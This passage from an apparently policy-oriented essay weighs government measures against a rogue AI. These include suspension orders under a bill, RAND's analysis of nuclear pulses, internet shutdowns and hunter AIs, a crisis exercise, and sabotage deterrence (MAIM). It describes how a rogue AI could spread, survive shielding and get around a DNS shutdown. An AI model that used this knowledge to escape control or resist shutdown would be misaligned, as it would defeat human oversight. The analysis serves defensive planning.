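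The bill requires proportionate action but not the least harmful action that would work, and these are separate conditions, as they are in the ethics of self-defence. If an agent had stolen $100 million, shutting down the model might be proportionate even though revoking one customer's access would have ended the incident. The June order had a similar fault. Anthropic answered the concern with a classifier that took at most two and a half weeks to build. Officials could have asked for a narrower interim restriction while they examined the evidence, such as blocking the kind of request in Amazon's report. A narrower restriction might not have been enough if they feared a much wider breach of Mythos 5, but they did not explain why in their letter.

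H.R. 9917 handles reversal better, because it requires companies to preserve the weights. Its main omission is a time limit. Suppose a suspension does 5 units of harm a day. If it always lasts 18 days, as the June order did, it does 90 units, and officials should be at least 9.5% sure of the danger before they order it. Now suppose the order lapses after four days unless investigators have confirmed the danger, and that four days are enough for them to find out. The threshold falls to about 2.3%, because a needless suspension would do only 20 units of harm. Both people who want the government to act early and people who fear it will act too often therefore have a reason to support a short time limit.

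A time limit would also make the power harder to misuse, because an official who can prolong a costly suspension indefinitely can use it to obtain concessions unrelated to the danger. While its models were under restriction, Anthropic was negotiating with the department that could release them. When the controls ended, it promised the government early access to future models, staff to help with testing, and computing power for joint research. Anthropic presents this as an extension of existing cooperation, and much of it may be useful.

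H.R. 9917 provides some protection against this, including a report to Congress on each order and review by a court. However, only the company can ask the Secretary to reconsider, so a hospital that lost a system it relied on could not, although it might suffer more. Requiring the Commerce Secretary's consent for a complete shutdown would add a second judgement, as two-person rules do elsewhere. If one of the two could not be reached, the other could still impose a short suspension. Giving several agencies separate powers to stop the same model would instead let the most alarmed agency decide for all of them.

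An outsider might also forge an order. The critic in Computer Weekly warns that shutdown buttons at the major AI companies would attract people who want to steal them or fake the instruction to press them. Fines of $20 million a day would give a company a strong reason to obey an order before checking it. The government could reduce this danger by agreeing with each company in advance on a second channel for confirming orders, which should take only minutes.

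## Measures against a rogue AI that would harm whole societies

A court order or an off switch in one building works only if people know where the system is running. If copies had spread around the world, officials might consider measures that damage the power supplies and networks of whole countries. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), written for RAND, examines three such measures: nuclear explosions that destroy electronics, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI sent to attack the rogue one. Vermeer defines a *rogue AI* as a system that acts outside human control, in ways its developers and users did not intend.

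He chose measures that might reach the whole world and that the United States could conceivably carry out alone at short notice. He left out microwave weapons and missile strikes on computing sites because they would be hard to use on that scale. He also assumes officials have established that the AI is spreading worldwide and is likely to cause an imminent catastrophe. In practice, they might still be arguing about both points when they had to decide.

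### A nuclear pulse

A nuclear warhead that explodes high above the ground produces an *electromagnetic pulse*, which induces high voltages in wires and can burn out electronics. It would be used to destroy the computers, communications and power supplies that the AI needs. At its strongest, the fastest part of the pulse reaches 50,000 volts per metre. Even a 1 cm antenna then picks up 500 volts, which can be enough to ruin small components, and longer wires pick up more.

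Each explosion produces a pulse of that strength over only a small area. The pulse generally reaches full strength on the ground only if the warhead explodes less than 100 km up. A pulse from that height can cover more than a million square kilometres, but most of that area gets less than half the peak strength. Only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Iceland, gets more than three-quarters of it. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States at that level would take 50 to 100 detonations, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. Larger warheads would not help much, because the pulse's strength levels off as warheads get larger. The atmosphere also needs an unknown time to recover after each explosion, which would give the AI time to react.

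For the plan to make sense, four assumptions must hold:

- The pulse damages or disrupts enough of the equipment the AI depends on.
- The United States has enough suitable warheads, and missiles to deliver them.
- The pulse hurts the AI more than it hurts people's ability to survive and fight back.
- Other nuclear powers do not respond with their own weapons.

How much damage an electromagnetic pulse would do is very uncertain. A windowless building with metal siding weakens the pulse tenfold, and many devices have some protection against static electricity. Vermeer thinks nobody can find this out without setting off a pulse.

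Shielding also makes the third assumption less likely. Large data centres may be among the better shielded buildings, while a slower part of the pulse can cause catastrophic damage to the power grid. Losing the grid would disrupt the AI too, but data centres have batteries and generators, and most homes do not. A pulse could therefore leave many of the AI's computers running while the people trying to stop it had no electricity.

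The fourth assumption may be the hardest to satisfy. Without advance warning and a believable explanation, the launch would look exactly like the start of a nuclear war. Vermeer considers it extremely unlikely that all four would hold, especially if the pulse had to cover the whole world. If officials know which data centres matter, he thinks cutting the power to those would be better.

### Shutting down the internet

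The purpose of a global internet shutdown would be to stop the AI from copying itself to new machines and to keep its copies from coordinating. Vermeer considers three ways to shut down the internet.

The first measure targets the system by which networks tell one another which addresses they can reach. A small group of backbone companies, called Tier 1 providers, can reach the entire internet. If nearly all of them withdrew their routes at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. But most of these companies are probably outside the United States, and nobody publishes a full list of them. Other networks might automatically reverse or filter out such an abnormal change. There are about 200,000 separately run networks, and a capable AI might find its own routes through the smaller ones.

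The second measure targets the domain name system, which translates names such as website addresses into the numbers that computers use. The system depends on 13 root servers run by 12 organisations. Nine of the organisations are based in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, so this may be the easiest option for the US government. However, the root servers have nearly 2,000 copies around the world, and other servers store recent answers, so most lookups would fail only after about a day. An AI could also store the numbers and do without names, so the attack would disrupt people more reliably than it would disrupt the AI.

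The third measure is to disconnect cables. Networks connect through more than 1,000 exchange points and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables, and disconnecting all of them would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites. Vermeer thinks that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some key groups of cables could disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private links would remain. Copying a large model's weights over these slow connections would be harder, so a partial shutdown might slow the AI's spread, but its copies might still work together by exchanging short messages.

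Even a complete internet shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to find and remove every copy, and organise the search without the internet. Meanwhile, banks, traffic control, emergency services, utilities and armed forces would lose connections they rely on.

### Sending AI against AI

Vermeer's third option has two versions. In one, which he credits to his RAND colleague Edward Geist, people would release *digital vermin*. These programs would spread from computer to computer, adapt to each one and use up its processing power on useless calculations, leaving less for the rogue AI. In the other, a *hunter/killer AI* would look for copies of the rogue AI and delete them.

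Both need advanced hacking skills. Vermeer thinks developers would probably have these by then, since the rogue AI would have them too. The vermin would also have to adapt faster than the rogue AI could remove them. A built-in kill switch would let people remove the vermin afterwards, but the rogue AI might find it and use it first.

A hunter AI has to be strong enough to beat the rogue AI and still obey people. Vermeer suspects these requirements may conflict, because the limits that keep the hunter under control could also make it lose. The hunter's advantage is that its owners could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have to steal computing power from scattered machines. Still, the Hugging Face attack is a reason for caution, because it began with agents that had only a narrow hacking task.

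Vermeer considers AI tools more likely to work than an internet shutdown or an electromagnetic pulse, though still highly speculative. He suggests combining the three, with AI tools first, then an internet shutdown to limit the rogue AI's spread, and the pulse only as a last resort. The order matters because one measure can hinder another. An AI sent to hunt the rogue AI cannot reach new machines once the network is down, and a government that has shut down the internet may find it harder to assure other nuclear powers that its missiles are not aimed at them.

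### How sure officials would have to be

The formula for the crew's intervention threshold applies to these measures too. If a measure does a fifth of the harm it might avert and works one time in four, it is justified only if officials are more than 80% sure that the AI will otherwise cause the disaster. If it works one time in five or less, even certainty would not justify it, because on average it would do at least as much harm as it averted. The table gives the threshold for other combinations.

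| Chance that the measure works | Does 5% of the harm it might avert | Does 20% | Does 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25% | Never justified | Never justified |
| 25% | 20% | 80% | Never justified |
| 50% | 10% | 40% | Never justified |
| 75% | 7% | 27% | 67% |

To reach an 80% threshold, officials who initially put the chance of disaster at 1% would need evidence about 400 times as likely to appear if the disaster is coming as if it is not. The crew at the tank needed that ratio to be only 5.8.

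Nobody knows how often any of these measures would work, and Vermeer gives no probabilities. But he lists the assumptions behind them, and the chance of success can shrink quickly when several must hold. The attack on domain names works only if the United States can shut down all the root servers, the AI depends on domain names, and stored answers are not enough to keep names working. If each condition has an independent 60% chance of holding, all three hold 22% of the time. For a measure that does a fifth of the harm it might avert, the threshold is then 93%.

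The formula accounts for retaliation only if officials include it in the collateral harm. Suppose the disaster would do 1,000 units of harm and a pulse would do 200. If the pulse also has a 10% chance of starting a nuclear exchange that would do another 500 units of harm, its expected collateral harm is 250. At an effectiveness of one in four, the pulse would avert at most 250 units on average, which is no more than the harm it would be expected to cause, so officials could not justify it even if they were certain of the danger.

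It also assumes that disaster is certain if people don't use the pulse. They might stop the AI another way, and the pulse could destroy the equipment they would need for that. If other means have a 15% chance of working, and the pulse has a 25% chance but rules them out, using it raises the overall chance of success by only 10 percentage points. The pulse would then avert 100 units of harm and cause 200.

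Some omitted considerations favour acting. An internet shutdown that fails to defeat the AI may still delay it long enough for people to clear it from important machines. Withdrawn internet routes can be restored, whereas burnt-out transformers have to be replaced, so a shutdown may be worth trying first if there is time to see whether it helps.

Global measures are also likely to work less well against more dangerous AIs. Officials can stop a weak AI with local measures. An AI that has survived those is more dangerous and more likely to have backups, shielded machines and its own ways to communicate without the internet. So a global measure is most useful against an AI that has spread too widely for local measures but still depends on equipment it cannot protect. That may be a narrow range, and officials would have trouble telling whether a particular AI fell within it.

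### The "Robot Insurgency" exercise

Officials might not even know that an AI was responsible. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise about this problem, which the researchers ran four times over two months beginning in spring 2025. Vermeer was one of the researchers, so the exercise's findings are not fully independent of his paper.

Each run lasted two hours. The players acted as senior US officials advising the president, and a facilitator played the national security adviser. In the first turn, a cyberattack struck vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks were under way around the world, and nobody knew who was behind them. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learned that AI agents had carried out the attack on their own. The agents had since spread worldwide and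 taken over factories, for unknown reasons.

The players' advice depended mainly on who they thought was attacking. If it was China, they saw an act of war and wanted a forceful response, including moves to forestall Chinese action around Taiwan. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad international coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks. They could not prepare for war with China while also asking for its help.

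The players found some "no-regret" steps that made sense whoever was attacking. These included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. Fear of further attacks pushed the players towards more aggressive and disruptive measures.

A simplified example shows when the no-regret steps are enough. It assumes only two possible attackers, and its figures are invented units of expected harm.

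| | A rival state is attacking | A rogue AI is attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare to fight the state | 200 | 1,000 |
| Cooperate with the state | 600 | 200 |
| Take the no-regret steps and investigate | 350 | 400 |

Officials should prepare to fight only if they think the chance of a rogue AI is below 20%, and should commit to cooperation only if they think it is above about 56%. Between those figures, they do best to take the no-regret steps and keep investigating, even if one attacker seems more likely than the other.

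Attribution may take longer than it did in the exercise. OpenAI and Hugging Face were slow to realise that they were investigating the same attack, although neither was trying to mislead the other. A state could also attack with AI agents and then claim to have lost control of them. The players therefore asked for ways to identify an agent's owner and to tell whether an attack was deliberate.

In the second turn the players wanted to strike back, and their ideas ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They were unsure which machines they could shut down, or what else would stop working if they did. In two runs they discussed whether to encourage the public to destroy machines that might be dangerous. Some were in favour, while others feared people would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

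Smith and colleagues report that many players thought current capabilities would be inadequate. The players wanted a response plan, secure communications, backup systems for essential services and a back channel to China, all arranged before a crisis.

The exercise is useful for finding gaps in preparation, but it cannot show how likely such an attack is or which response would work. The researchers chose to emphasise loss of control. They also told the players the true cause in the second turn, whereas a real president might receive only conflicting, unconfirmed reports about the attacker. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials, and most of the others were analysts from RAND or elsewhere.

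### Sabotaging a rival's AI project

A government could act earlier, while the system it fears is still in a few known buildings. Sabotage or a missile strike is then more likely to succeed, but the government has less evidence that the system would ever do harm.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states will want to do this anyway, and that the threat can be made into a stabilising deterrent. They reason that if only one state had *superintelligence*, meaning AI that surpasses people in nearly every domain, it might develop weapons so quickly that it could dominate its rivals and even escape the threat of nuclear retaliation. The rivals could not trust a promise to use the AI peacefully, and they would also be in danger if the state lost control of it.

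Rival states would therefore try to disrupt the project before it succeeded, first by covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run, and then if necessary by open cyberattack or missile strike. A state that expected this would have less reason to start. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this arrangement *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, but under that nuclear doctrine states threaten to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM they threaten to wreck the project before it succeeds.

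Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the deterrent threat is credible. Advanced AI needs large data centres that give off too much heat to hide easily underground. Security at most AI companies is lax, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Removing these weaknesses would take time and money that a developer needs to stay competitive.

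Others doubt that a threat would be enough. In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) object that a state loses about as much by stopping its own project as by having it sabotaged, so it may prefer to carry on and hope. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that deterrence would probably slow AI progress but not stop it permanently. If better security made covert sabotage impossible, only the threat of missiles would remain, a situation the paper considers dangerously unstable.

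The threshold depends heavily on the method. Suppose a rival's success would do 1,000 units of harm. Corrupting a training run does 10 units of harm and works 40% of the time, so it is justified if the probability of the rival's success is believed to be above 2.5%. A missile strike works 60% of the time and does 20 units of harm directly, but it also has a 5% chance of starting a war that does 5,000, so its threshold is 45%. A state that followed these figures would often carry out needless covert sabotage, and a rival that discovered it might retaliate, which would raise the expected harm of sabotage well above 10 units.

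### Whether states can see enough

The hidden state is how close a rival country is to superintelligence. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that neither the United States nor China could observe the other's progress well enough. A false alarm could lead to an unnecessary attack and then to war. If a country missed the signs, its rival might achieve dominance before anyone tried to stop it.

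Spies and satellites can count chips and data centres, but new algorithms may matter just as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a strong model that cost far less than its American competitors, and senior US policymakers said they were surprised. Counting chips can also lead observers to overestimate a country's AI development, since the country may want the chips for an ordinary cloud computing service.

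Arnold adds that a breakthrough could come too quickly for a rival to notice and respond, and that a dozen or more American laboratories, some with several sites, are a lot to watch. A state that fears sabotage has a reason to hide its progress or spread false information about it. Spying can also raise tensions, because a spy who can measure a rival's progress can often steal its methods too.

These gaps could push both sides to strike early, because each would know that the other might attack on a mistaken belief. Even a small error rate adds up over time. If each of two states has an independent 5% chance every year of wrongly concluding that the other is about to win, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them will do so within ten years.

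*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) asks what could serve as a *red line*, an activity that would trigger sabotage. The activity has to be visible from outside, and it might not be if a state could get there with a little extra training on an existing model. Security would also need to be strong enough to keep out terrorists and criminals but weak enough for a rival state to look in and interfere. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, points out that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, a nuclear attack. *Refining MAIM*, by MIRI, a research institute that wants to prevent the development of superintelligence, says that deterrence through sabotage assumes a level of AI progress that outsiders can detect and interrupt in time.

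### The replies

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence, and that abandoning MAIM would not remove them. States that cannot see one another's progress may attack early even without a theory of deterrence. MAIM at least proposes agreed steps of escalation, discussions about red lines, and inspections. They think states will accept inspections only if they have a strong reason to, and that the threat of sabotage gives them one.

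This reply shows that Arnold's objections are not reasons to prefer an unregulated race. But states could seek inspections without threatening to attack, and a doctrine that treats sabotage as legitimate might make it more common before the inspections exist. The central difficulty also remains, because a government deciding next year whether to strike will have to use the evidence it has then.

Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line at *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems carry out AI research with full autonomy. They expect most such efforts to take months or years to reach superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act. They also argue that a vague red line can still deter. For example, American generals have said they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They haven't said exactly how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival seems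 eager to test the threshold.

The comparison is less useful for detection. A destroyed power grid is obvious to everyone, but people outside a laboratory can't easily tell whether its staff or its AI systems are directing the research. A state may deter a rival by being vague about how it would respond, but if it can't tell whether the rival has crossed the line, it could start a war by mistake.

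Hendrycks and Khoja also say that if a rival strengthens its defences and refuses to negotiate despite growing pressure, other states will have ample confirmation of its hostile intentions. That evidence may be weak, because a state with peaceful aims also has reason to protect expensive data centres from sabotage. If 90% of states seeking dominance and 60% of other states would do this, seeing it raises a 20% belief that the rival seeks dominance to only 27%. The evidence would be much stronger if the states had first agreed to leave their projects open to inspection, since a state with nothing to hide would then have less reason to close them.

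Inspections could make the greatest difference, because they would reduce both false alarms and misses. Hendrycks and Khoja mention AI-assisted inspections of data centres and technology to verify where chips are. They describe the early work as promising, but Arnold objects that states may reach the dangerous stage before such tools are ready.

### Lowering the stakes beforehand

Two RAND proposals rely less on threats. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr suggests combining mutual restraint, assurances and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to focus on avoiding disaster during the transition to advanced AI and keeping its long-term options open, whatever course the technology takes.

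Resilience also affects when extreme measures are justified. Suppose hospitals, banks and utilities could work for a week without the internet, so that a shutdown did 50 units of harm instead of 200. If the shutdown had a one in four chance of preventing a disaster of 1,000 units, the probability of disaster needed to justify it would fall from 80% to 20%. The same preparations might also reduce the harm the AI could do to 800 units, which would put the threshold at 25%. They would help in a storm or an ordinary cyberattack too, so a government could justify paying for them even if it didn't believe a rogue AI was a threat.
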